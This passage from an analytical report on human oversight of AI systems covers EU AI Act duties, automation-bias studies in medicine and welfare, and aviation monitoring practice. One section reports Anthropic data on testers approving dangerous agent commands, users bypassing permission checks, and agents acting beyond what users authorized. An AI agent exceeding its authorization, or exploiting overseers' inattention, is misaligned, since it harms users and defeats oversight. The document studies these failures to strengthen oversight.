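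The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures, the accuracy users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The provider of the benefits system might have to disclose, for example, that its recommendations are less accurate for people whose income changes every month. A similar rule would presumably have required Ford to mention that its cruise control did not slow down for some stopped cars. Article 13 also covers the kind of information that seemed to help Bagheri and Jamieson's participants notice failures.

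However, the instructions are for the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation using the system. Neither Article 13 nor the article on deployers' duties expressly requires the welfare office to show them to its officers. An office that has to train its officers has good reason to share the instructions, but a manager could easily condense a long document into a page and leave out the sentence about changing incomes. The instructions also have to be both "concise" and "complete", and a provider worried about liability will probably care more about completeness.

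The clause on automation bias is unusual because it brings a psychological concept into law. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say that responsibility for reducing this bias is divided between providers and deployers in an "asymmetric" way. The provider must enable the officer to stay aware of the bias, while her employer, the deployer, decides how many cases she handles and whether disagreeing with the system is held against her. Awareness alone may not help much, because in an experiment by Skitka and colleagues, teaching people about the bias reduced only commission errors.

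Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must have "separately verified and confirmed" it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. "Separately" probably means each person has to do her own check, but it is less clear whether the second person may see the first one's answer. Seeing it can make her check less carefully.

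### What the employer has to assign

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the welfare office to use the system according to the instructions. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and generally keep the logs for at least six months. These duties are from the text as it stood in May 2026, before it was amended that summer.

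If the office has reason to think that following the instructions could create a risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The office therefore has a clear rule for when to stop following one of its documents, which the crew at Überlingen didn't have. But the duty belongs to the office, not to individual officers. An officer who notices that the system keeps refusing people with foreign documents needs to know whom to tell, and Article 26 does not require a reporting route inside the organisation. A sensible employer would infer the need for one and create it.

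Colleagues who use the system but are not its designated overseers have weaker protection. The Act used to require organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reduced this to a duty to take measures that help staff develop that knowledge, partly because the stricter duty burdened smaller companies.

Some organisations may not realise that they have any duties. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act reports repeatedly seeing the same gaps in their evidence. The first misconception the practitioner lists is "That is the vendor's job". The article gives no counts, so it is unclear how common this misconception is.

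According to Data Protection Report, an organisation can become the provider by putting its own brand on another company's high-risk system or by creating an AI agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs. If the welfare office built its own agent from a general-purpose model to assess applications, it would presumably have to write the instructions for use as well as follow them.

### When the duties begin

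None of these duties for high-risk systems applied yet in October 2026. The amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| System | When Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| A new system in one of the eight areas, such as benefits or hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| A new system covered by product safety law, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| A system already in use before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
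| A system already in use and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The welfare office would therefore have until August 2030 to comply if it began using its system in November 2027 and did not change the design significantly. If it began a month later, the duties would apply immediately. Osborne Clarke gives medical devices as its example of the second group, so the clinician's employer would have eight months longer to prepare than an office buying a new benefits system.

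The amended Act requires the Commission to issue more detailed guidelines on applying the articles about oversight, including Article 26. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, already has one on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

There is also a draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October. DIN describes it as a source of concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It isn't specific to any sector, so it can give little guidance on what a benefits officer should look for in a rent contract.

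### An officer with sixty cases a day

The officer's other documents could easily conflict with each other, even if the law is consistent. Only the first row of the following table describes real rules. The rules in the other rows are invented, though each would be reasonable on its own.

| Source | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI Act | The office gives the officer training, authority and support |
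| Instructions for use | An officer checks the original documents before every refusal |
| Employer's policy | Officers follow the recommendation unless they have good reason not to, and justify every override in writing |
| Professional rules | Officers decide each case on its merits |
| Performance target | Officers decide 60 cases a day |

The employer's policy and the professional rules may or may not conflict, depending on what counts as a good reason. The conflict between the instructions and the target is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose it takes five minutes to read a recommendation and a summary of the application. Checking the original documents takes another 20 minutes, and justifying an override another 30. If the officer works for 450 minutes and makes *r* full checks and *v* overrides, then

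60 × 5 + 20*r* + 30*v* = 450,

so 20*r* + 30*v* = 150. She has time for seven full checks if none of them leads to an override, but only three if all of them do. On a day when the system recommends 12 refusals, she can't follow the instructions and meet the target.

She has the authority to override the system in all 12 cases, but each override leaves her time for one and a half fewer checks. Article 26 doesn't mention time. The "necessary support" that the office owes her seems to include enough time to do the job, but the text leaves this open.

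No study has measured what this officer would do. Pilots tended to follow the rule their examiners enforced. Similarly, she might well follow the target, because her manager can see how many cases she has closed more easily than how carefully she read them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI system's output quickly instead of examining it.

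The provider can't prevent this conflict by writing better instructions, because it has to identify the oversight measures before it sells the system, when it may not know whether the buyer has two officers or 200. Article 26 leaves the office free to organise its own staff to carry out the measures, but that doesn't help an office with too few officers. The conflict is again inferred from the texts. A provider could avoid much of it by consulting its customers early.

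### What counts as effective?

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively but gives no measure of effectiveness. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. A person can take over when the system fails, find and correct its errors, or work with it so that the two perform better together than either would alone.

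The choice of standard can decide whether the officer passes. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. She corrects 20 of the 50 but also changes 30 recommendations that were right. She has caught 40 per cent of the errors, but the office ends up with 60 wrong decisions, 10 more than it would have had without her.

More generally, let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *f* the share of its correct recommendations that she wrongly changes. She reduces the number of errors only if

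*eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

If the system errs in 5 per cent of cases and she corrects 40 per cent of those errors, she introduces more errors than she corrects once she wrongly changes more than about 2.1 per cent of the correct recommendations. In the example she changes 3.2 per cent. This comparison treats all errors as equally bad. If she had prevented 20 wrongful refusals and caused 30 small overpayments, most people would probably call her oversight effective.

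An employer can't tell which of these situations it is in without checking a sample of final decisions against the right answers. Logs that show only how often officers override the system aren't enough, and Article 14 doesn't expressly require the employer to check the decisions.

### Graders who did the work again

People given a vague oversight role may go back to doing their old job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports this from workshops with six computer science students and six psychology researchers, who all had experience grading tests and worked in groups of three.

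The researchers gave participants test answers that an AI system had already graded, along with a sample solution. They told participants that university regulations required a person to check whether the grades were valid and identify possible errors. Each participant had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or just under 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They found this inefficient and often frustrating. One admitted they had "reverted to old habits of grading exams" despite knowing the task was to oversee the AI.

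When the overseers looked for a better approach, they chose different ones. Some wanted to find points that the AI had awarded unjustly. Others wanted to find students who had failed because the AI was too strict, and some thought of checking whichever answers were easiest or most fun. These are reasonable responses to an instruction to identify possible errors, but they would find different errors. A student who failed by one point would be much more likely to get a correction from an overseer looking for overly strict grading than from one looking for unjustly awarded points.

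Participants described four needs: to understand their role and responsibilities clearly, to understand the AI, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with colleagues or with the AI itself. These needs were connected. For example, one participant thought that more information about the system would have made it easier to switch from grading to overseeing.

The participants then designed their own screens on paper. Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each grade because it would encourage people to grade every test again. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers so that overseers could concentrate on the important ones. A screen can thus work as an instruction, and may conflict with the written one. If the benefits officer is supposed to look for patterns across cases under the written policy, but her screen shows one application at a time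 with an "approve" button, she'll probably approve or reject them one by one.

Faas and colleagues combined these results with SMART, a theory of work design which holds that good work is stimulating, lets people master their tasks, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They derived 12 points for designers to consider, including how a screen affects the way overseers understand their role. Some of the points may conflict. For example, participants wanted an AI that behaved like a colleague, but the researchers note that this could increase bias.

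The workshops are good evidence that people can interpret the same oversight task in several ways, but weaker evidence about which interpretation works, because the analysis covered what participants did and felt, not how many grading errors they found. The short time limit may also have made regrading seem worse than it would be in an office. The participants had not used AI for grading before and might have settled on a common method with practice.

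### Defining the job, or doubting that anyone can do it

Gaube and colleagues think organisations should define oversight in much more detail. Their framework separates the task people do with the AI from the job of overseeing it, and divides oversight into layers. In the welfare office, the officer would correct individual recommendations. A technical team would look for problems across thousands of cases and could have the system retrained, and a compliance officer would enforce the legal requirements.

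This division resolves a difficulty that Article 14 leaves open. Oversight is supposed to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, but an officer who sees one application at a time can't tell whether the system refuses one group more often than another. Someone has to look at the totals to find that out. If a policy makes the officer responsible for fairness without giving her these figures, she can't do what it requires.

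The framework includes a template in which an organisation records who watches what, how often they look, when they intervene and who has the power to stop the system. A cockpit monitoring procedure has to cover nearly the same points. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people had formal oversight duties and that each might leave the job to the other. The experiments on shared monitoring suggest this is a real danger. But the template's designers ran these four trials themselves, and the trials do not show that organisations using it catch more errors than others.

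Ben Green made a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people can't do the oversight the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. For example, a welfare office can buy software with known faults, reassure the public that an officer reviews every decision, and blame the officer when an applicant wrongly loses their home. Green proposed that agencies instead show in advance that a system is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight, then submit this justification to public review.

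His survey is about what the policies assume, so it doesn't provide a rate of contradictions to set beside ICAO's count for airlines.

Others have similar worries about the AI Act. A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea". *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims there is no evidence that human oversight works.

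The Act partly avoids Green's objection. A system overseen by an officer must still meet the other requirements, and Article 14 oversight is meant to address, in particular, the risks that remain after the provider has met those requirements. A provider therefore can't sell an inaccurate benefits system and rely on the officer to correct its errors.

British law gives more weight to the person's presence. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. People affected by a significant decision of this kind get safeguards, such as the right to contest it and to have a person intervene. These safeguards don't apply if the officer's involvement is meaningful, so her employer has a reason to call it meaningful. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling,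 but the Act doesn't specify how long the officer must spend on a case or how often she should disagree with the system. Green's argument seems stronger here than against the AI Act, because five minutes of an officer's time could change an applicant's rights.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of Green's argument and cite his warning that overseers may create only an illusion of control. They also acknowledge that some systems may be impossible to oversee in real time. They disagree with Green mainly about what to do first. He wants proof that oversight works before an agency relies on it, while their framework starts by describing the overseer's job properly.

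A proper description would make it easier to demand the proof Green calls for. If the welfare office had to write down that each officer has seven and a half minutes per case and needs 25 for a full check, an inspector could see that officers can't fully check every case. But an office could also fill in the template with confident but vague statements and use it as further reassurance. To prevent this, someone outside the office would have to compare the document with what officers do, and be able to stop the system if the two don't match.

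## How well do people oversee AI systems in practice?

When researchers plant errors in an AI system's output, the people checking it often accept them. Radiologists have followed wrong suggestions about mammograms, and software testers have approved dangerous commands. But people also reject good advice, and on several measures doctors do better with AI than without it. How often an overseer disagrees with a system is therefore a poor measure of how well she oversees it. Studies in which the researchers knew the right answer are more useful, and several come from medicine.

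### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung disease with and without an AI system. They made 5,264 diagnoses with the system's help, and its prediction was wrong in only 120 (2.3 per cent).

| Diagnosis without AI | Diagnosis with AI | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4,327 |
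| Wrong | Right | 477 |
| Right | Wrong | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 428 (by subtraction) |

The pathologists' accuracy rose from about 83 to 91 per cent when they used the AI. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right diagnosis 26 times and the AI's incorrect diagnosis 93 times.

Those 93 cases are weaker evidence of automation bias than they seem, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Pathologists were right on their own in at most 39 of the 120 cases: these 12, the 26 they got right in the end, and one in which they gave a different wrong answer. So when they had been right on their own, they switched to the AI's wrong answer at least 31 per cent of the time.

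Some of those 12 changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since a pathologist who reads the same case twice may not reach the same diagnosis. But inconsistency seems to have been rare. Apart from the 12, pathologists went from right to wrong only 20 times in more than 4,300 cases. They may have been less consistent on the cases the AI got wrong, though, because those were probably harder.

The same figures suggest that the pathologists also trusted the AI too little. The AI's prediction was right in about 366 of the 460 cases they ended up misdiagnosing, assuming both counts define a right diagnosis the same way. A pathologist who accepted every prediction would have been right 97.7 per cent of the time. Accepting every prediction wouldn't be safe at a hospital whose patients or equipment differ from those in the study, but the figures show that overriding the AI more often doesn't always improve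 oversight.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the doctor and the AI tend to err on different cases. In the lung study, they often erred on the same cases. Pathologists working alone were wrong about 17 per cent of the time, so if their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have been wrong in about 21 of the 120 cases the AI got wrong, but they were wrong in at least 81. The paper also notes that official guidance on AI in medicine regularly asks for human oversight but seldom explains when a person should step in or how a hospital could check whether the oversight works.

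A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect of wrong advice. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Share rated correctly with a right suggestion | Share rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
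|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The figures compare accuracy with right and wrong advice, so part of the difference may come from right advice helping rather than wrong advice hurting. A comparison with no advice would separate the two effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved without any.

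### Attempts to make wrong advice less harmful

In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Explanations can also increase trust in a wrong answer.

Telling people that advice comes from a machine may not help either. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried. If this is typical, part of what looks like automation bias is a general tendency to follow advice, and a warning about AI would address only part of the problem.

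Another approach is to show no prediction when the AI is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. They made some decisions without AI predictions, some with inaccurate predictions, and some with the inaccurate predictions withheld. Inaccurate predictions led clinicians to treat some patients who did not need treatment and leave untreated some who did. Withholding these predictions largely restored the clinicians' accuracy, but they still left more patients untreated than when they worked without AI.

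Only clinicians who were new to AI had this last problem. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that the patient was well, much as an operator does nothing because no alarm has sounded. Adding a sentence that explains what a missing prediction means might prevent this, and would be easy to test.

In these studies, researchers changed the advice or its presentation but did not change the clinicians' duties. The results show that people often miss errors, but they don't show whether a clearer instruction to check would have helped.

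Other trials suggest that doctors are more independent. *AI Consilium* cites reviews from 2026 in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one on several diagnostic measures, though the benefit varied and publication bias may have inflated it. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access to it clearly did not just copy its answers, and might have scored higher if they had.

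*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of medical AI assistants have used written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where researchers checked whether physicians were adopting a chatbot's assessments. The researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes who had received the chatbot's help, but did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that physicians weren't directly adopting its assessments. The result is reassuring, but the notes could also look alike because the chatbot usually agreed with what physicians would have written anyway. The test doesn't show how the physicians would have handled a wrong assessment.

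### Officials who had the final say

In public services, it is often harder to know whether a decision was right. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. A caseworker interviewed each person and matched the answers to options on a list, and the system then recommended a group. Caseworkers could accept the recommendation without justifying it, but *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that if they chose another group, the system recorded the change and they had to type a justification.

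*Poland*, by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decisions, cites early statistics in which caseworkers overrode just under 1 per cent of results. A later figure is below 4 per cent. Caseworkers mostly lacked time to consider cases in detail, and they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

The ministry presented the system as advice and left the final decision to staff, but it also wanted job centres to make decisions in a more standard way. A caseworker who often used her own judgement, as the first aim allowed, would undermine the second. AlgorithmWatch found that in many areas the computer in effect made the decision, while in others staff treated its result as only one part of a broader assessment.

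Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why caseworkers rarely overrode an automated system they were critical of. They attribute the reluctance partly to policy, including its ambiguity, and partly to how the offices were organised. This is some of the most direct evidence that unclear instructions affect how people oversee automated decisions. But the caseworkers also faced electronic surveillance and difficult working conditions, so the study can't isolate how much the ambiguity contributed.

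The override rate also missed cases in which some caseworkers adjusted the answers they entered so that the system would recommend the group they wanted. These cases appear in the statistics as agreement with the system. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, so acceptance of the results was not good evidence that caseworkers approved of it.

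No one could say how many results caseworkers should have changed, or how many errors they missed, because there was no standard for which group was right for a person. The law required help "appropriate" to a person's needs, but the ministry had set the scoring formula to put about 20 per cent of people in the first group, 60 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. It had not tested whether the groups matched people's needs.

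Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, not parliament, had decided which personal data it could use. The government abolished the system in 2019. The ruling was about legal procedure, not how well caseworkers had overseen the system.

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend, harm themselves or become violent. Staff interview prisoners every six months and enter the results, and an official called a validator decides whether the calculated risk level fits. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, from about 2021, a justice department official said the result guides decisions but is not binding. He estimated that the validators' decisions matched it in at least 95 per cent of cases, though this is not an official count.

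Data from a 2014 report imply that about 82 per cent of the prisoners whom the tool rated as medium or high risk did not reoffend. This doesn't necessarily mean that the validators agreed with the tool too readily, because an official can reasonably call a 30 per cent chance of reoffending high, even though a person with that chance probably won't reoffend. Castillo Ocaranza, a computing researcher who has studied the tool, considers it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials. If so, validators who overrode it more often might not have made better decisions.

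*El Estado algorítmico* is more critical, concluding that human oversight of RisCanvi and a similar Spanish system is ineffective in practice because automation bias and institutional pressure lead officials to set their own judgement aside. It draws on legal sources, technical assessments and institutional documents, which can show the pressure on officials but are weaker evidence of what a validator thought about a particular prisoner.

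Catalonia was still using RisCanvi in February 2025, when Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reported that the government planned to update it that year. An earlier audit, Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), had proposed improvements to the algorithm and its transparency. Ara also reported that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, either because they had never had one or because its six months had run out. Override rates would not reveal this gap, because validators had no valid score to correct.

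### What a low override rate can hide

If officials override 40 of every 1,000 results, the quality of their oversight depends on which 40 they choose and how many of the 1,000 were wrong.

| Results that were wrong | Wrong results they corrected | Right results they changed | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 40 | 0 | 360 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 80 |

All three groups of officials have the same override rate, but those in the first row make no mistakes, those in the second miss nine errors in ten, and those in the third double the number of wrong decisions. In the symbols used above for the benefits officer, the override rate is *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*, and *e*, *h* and *f* can't be worked out from that rate alone.

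An overseer who caught every error the lung AI made would have overridden only 2.3 per cent of its predictions. The Polish override rate would therefore not be alarming if the Polish system had been as accurate. But caseworkers in Poland disagreed with the computer and lacked the time or confidence to change its results, which is better evidence of poor oversight.

### Approving an agent's commands

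Claude Code, an AI programming agent made by Anthropic, carries out a task in many steps, such as finding a fault in a program, changing the code and testing it. In manual mode, the user has to approve many of these steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the requests. Anthropic thinks many users click without reading, though it acknowledges that most requests are probably safe.

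Anthropic also tested users with requests for which it knew the right answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, though nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline resembles automation complacency, but testers who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start.

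The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study measured, and Anthropic doesn't report what they knew about the purpose of the requests. Some may have thought their job was to finish the coding task and that the requests were a formality. The study therefore can't show whether testers were careless or misunderstood their role.

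Anthropic published these results when it announced that an automated check would replace most of the requests by default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Even if ordinary users did twice as well as the testers, the gap would still be very large.

In this study, a person would have added little as a second safeguard, because testers rarely caught what the check missed. They caught six of the 116 commands that it missed, or about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of the commands that it blocked. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to those of the check, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that the check and the testers missed some of the same commands because those commands looked harmless.

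People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them to review a whole plan. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Plans are easier to compare with what the user wanted, and users see far fewer of them. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39 per cent does not measure how often they catch errors. A sensible plan can also lead to a dangerous command later.

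Many users have turned off some or all of an AI agent's permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about certain commands. If an employer's policy relies on staff approving each action, that review may not be taking place.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a conflict at the company of an engineer called Kai. Engineers there hated approving requests, but skipping the permission checks was too dangerous for the company to allow. Now that an automated check is available, Kai runs three or four sessions at once and looks in when he thinks he needs to. When the work affects other teams, he goes back to reviewing it himself. His rule seems sensible, but it is his own, and a colleague could easily choose a different one. The account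 is also promotional and covers only one person.

Anthropic recommends that users still review the agent's actions themselves for "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure" (the systems that serve real customers), but its article doesn't define "high-stakes". One programmer might apply the term to any change that touches a customer database, and another only to changes that nobody can undo. Both could believe they were following the advice while reviewing very different numbers of actions.

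### Does the evidence from older automation apply?

Studies of pilots and plant operators are useful for understanding AI oversight only as far as the jobs are alike. The results above suggest that the basic problem is the same, since people accept wrong output from systems that usually work. None of these studies varied how clearly people understood their duties, so we can only infer whether unclear duties do more harm with AI than with an autopilot. The answer probably depends on which feature of the work one considers.

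#### Rare failures

People are bad at noticing rare failures in both settings, but an overseer of AI may get less feedback. A pilot who misses a wrong altitude will often hear about it from the controller. If a benefits system errs once in 1,000 cases, an officer who handles 60 cases a day will see an error about every 17 working days, and if she misses it, she may never find out. Without that feedback, she can't learn from experience how much checking is enough.

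Unclear duties are likely to matter more here, because the person overseeing the system has little besides her instructions to go by. Her manager can't easily correct her either. If he rechecks 100 random cases, there is a 90 per cent chance that none contains an error, so he usually can't tell from the sample how well she detects errors.

#### Speed

An agent can act much faster than a person can review its actions. If an engineer supervises four agents and each asks for approval once a minute, he has 15 seconds for each request, provided he does nothing else. Telling him more clearly to read every request would not give him more time.

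When a system finishes an action before anyone could stop it, unclear duties matter less and whether it waits for approval matters more. Someone still has to decide which actions should wait, and vague wording does harm here because the person who sets up the agent may never consider an action the policy doesn't mention. Aviation is only a partial guide, because the crews at Überlingen had about half a minute to respond to a single command, whereas the engineer faces a long series of commands.

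#### Errors that are hard to see

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, automation bias increases as an answer becomes harder to verify. A pilot can compare the altimeter with the assigned altitude in a second, but a housing officer may be unable to tell a wrong refusal of support from a right one without reading the original documents. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the plausible concern that fluent, confident text from language models makes this bias worse, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

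Clear duties can help if the evidence exists and the overseer needs to know that she may take the time to look at it. They help less if she could not recognise the error anyway. In the 81 cases that pathologists had got wrong without the AI, a policy requiring careful checks would probably not have been enough for them to catch its errors. They would have needed another test or a colleague with different knowledge.

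#### Open-ended tasks

Unclear duties probably matter most when people oversee AI systems. An autopilot has a target altitude, so both pilots know what a deviation is. But a programmer may ask an AI agent to make a website faster without having a list of acceptable steps. If the agent deletes old files, that might be what she wanted or a serious mistake.

When Anthropic examined real sessions for harmful actions, it rated both how much harm an action did and how explicitly the user had asked for it, because severity alone would not show whether the agent had done more than the user authorized. An overseer has to make a similar judgement while the agent works. If nobody has told her what the agent may do, she cannot judge whether its actions are allowed, however closely she watches.

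#### Systems that change

Frequent new versions of an AI system may not keep its overseers alert, because the overseers may not know that anything has changed. In the classic complacency experiment, people caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied, but they had experienced the changes repeatedly. In 2015, the Polish ministry altered its scoring formula in a way that it expected to affect the grouping of more than 10 per cent of the unemployed, yet the caseworker's on-screen task stayed the same.

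An update to an AI system can make its instructions wrong. A list of the system's known weaknesses may describe last year's version, and an officer who follows it will check the wrong cases. An update can also change the user's job. When Anthropic made the automated check the default, users who accepted it went from approving most actions one at a time to deciding for themselves when to review them. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare, similarly describes caseworkers who must keep adapting to new systems while their tasks and responsibilities shift. Unclear duties are therefore likely to matter more with AI than in aviation, where airlines usually train pilots before giving them a different aircraft.

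#### Untrained overseers

Pilots and reactor operators train for years, but many people who oversee AI have no comparable preparation. When the nuclear crews met a vague caution, they could fall back on training and local custom. A clerk who is new to an AI system has neither, so she is more likely to miss a step that her instructions leave out.

The medical studies partly support this. Non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong AI advice more often, and the clinicians who left patients untreated when the AI gave no prediction were new to AI. Clear instructions would probably help such people more than they would help experts, provided that they know enough to follow them. In its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor asks that operators have the necessary expertise. But even the very experienced radiologists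 misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice.

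## How should monitoring duties be written?

A monitoring duty has to cover every step of the job, from what to watch to which rule takes priority in a conflict. Aviation authorities have published detailed advice on writing such duties. Most of it rests on expert judgement rather than on tests comparing different wordings, but a writer can use it to turn a vague instruction into one that a benefits officer could follow.

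### Advice from aviation

Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". In *AC 120-71A* (2003), an advisory circular for airlines, the FAA preferred "pilot monitoring", because studies of crews and accidents had shown how much depended on that pilot's checks. But the new name did not specify the pilot's duties. When the FAA replaced the circular with *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), it noted, without giving a count, that airlines' manuals still did not always clearly define the two pilots' roles.

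The FAA's definition has the pilot monitoring call out deviations and intervene "if necessary", which is vague by itself, but the FAA also asks each airline to write down what counts as a deviation, what the pilot monitoring must say, and when that pilot takes over. In its example, the pilot monitoring calls "1-dot high" because the aircraft is above its proper path to the runway. The pilot flying should answer "correcting" and correct the path. If two such calls in a row get no response and safety requires it, the pilot monitoring takes control and abandons the landing. A junior pilot reluctant to overrule a captain probably finds it easier to take control when the airline has agreed to it in advance.

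An airline can sometimes improve monitoring by removing another duty. One airline required an announcement to passengers whenever the aircraft passed 10,000 feet. The announcement occupied one pilot when controllers were likely to assign a new altitude or radio frequency, so the airline dropped it.

In the CAA's *Monitoring Matters* (2013), British consultants and airlines urged operators to adopt more prescriptive monitoring procedures. They based their advice on a review of research and current practice, and on evaluation sessions that the consultants watched at six airlines. The CAA did not make the advice compulsory.

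One of their case studies shows why a numerical limit may not be enough. In September 2007, the automatic throttle of a Boeing 737 disconnected on the approach to Bournemouth, and the crew did not respond to the flashing red warning. By the time the wing flaps were fully out, the speed was 5 knots below the target for the final approach. The crew then ran the landing checklist. When the captain, who was monitoring, put the checklist away, he saw that the speed was 10 knots low, called "speed" and took control. The aircraft pitched up steeply and stalled before the crew recovered. A rule to speak up at 5 knots low would have helped only if another rule had assigned someone to watch the speed during the checklist.

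The Flight Safety Foundation's 2014 guide to monitoring the flight path divides a flight into periods of low, medium and high vulnerability to deviations, so that crews can do other tasks outside the most vulnerable periods. The FAA similarly wants pilots to learn when deviations are most likely, or when there is least time to correct them, and to plan their other work around those times.

### One instruction, rewritten

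Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to draft decisions on housing support claims, and the office's policy is to "monitor the system and intervene when necessary". The rules and figures that follow are hypothetical.

The policy doesn't name anyone, so two officers could easily each leave the job to the other. The office can give the job to the officer named on the claim. If she is away, a supervisor passes the claim to a colleague, who has to accept it. The FAA wants pilots to hand over control in the same way, with one pilot assigning it and the other accepting it, both aloud.

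"Monitor the system" could mean reading the drafts or watching for error messages. Here the officer compares the income and rent in the draft with the claimant's payslips and rental contract. She types in the figures from the documents before her screen shows the draft's figures, rather than just ticking a box marked "checked". The FAA similarly discourages pilots from answering checklist items with "checked", because reading out the actual setting gives them a better chance to notice an error. Typing in the figures also gives the office a record of the officer's checks, which may matter because people who shared a task in Cymek's experiments checked more when they expected individual feedback.

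The procedure can tie the officer's checks to an event instead of using a word like "regularly". The FAA warns that pilots may forget or rush a checklist if they can start it at any time within a long period. The officer makes a full check before any refusal goes out. She also checks one in 20 draft approvals, which the system picks at random.

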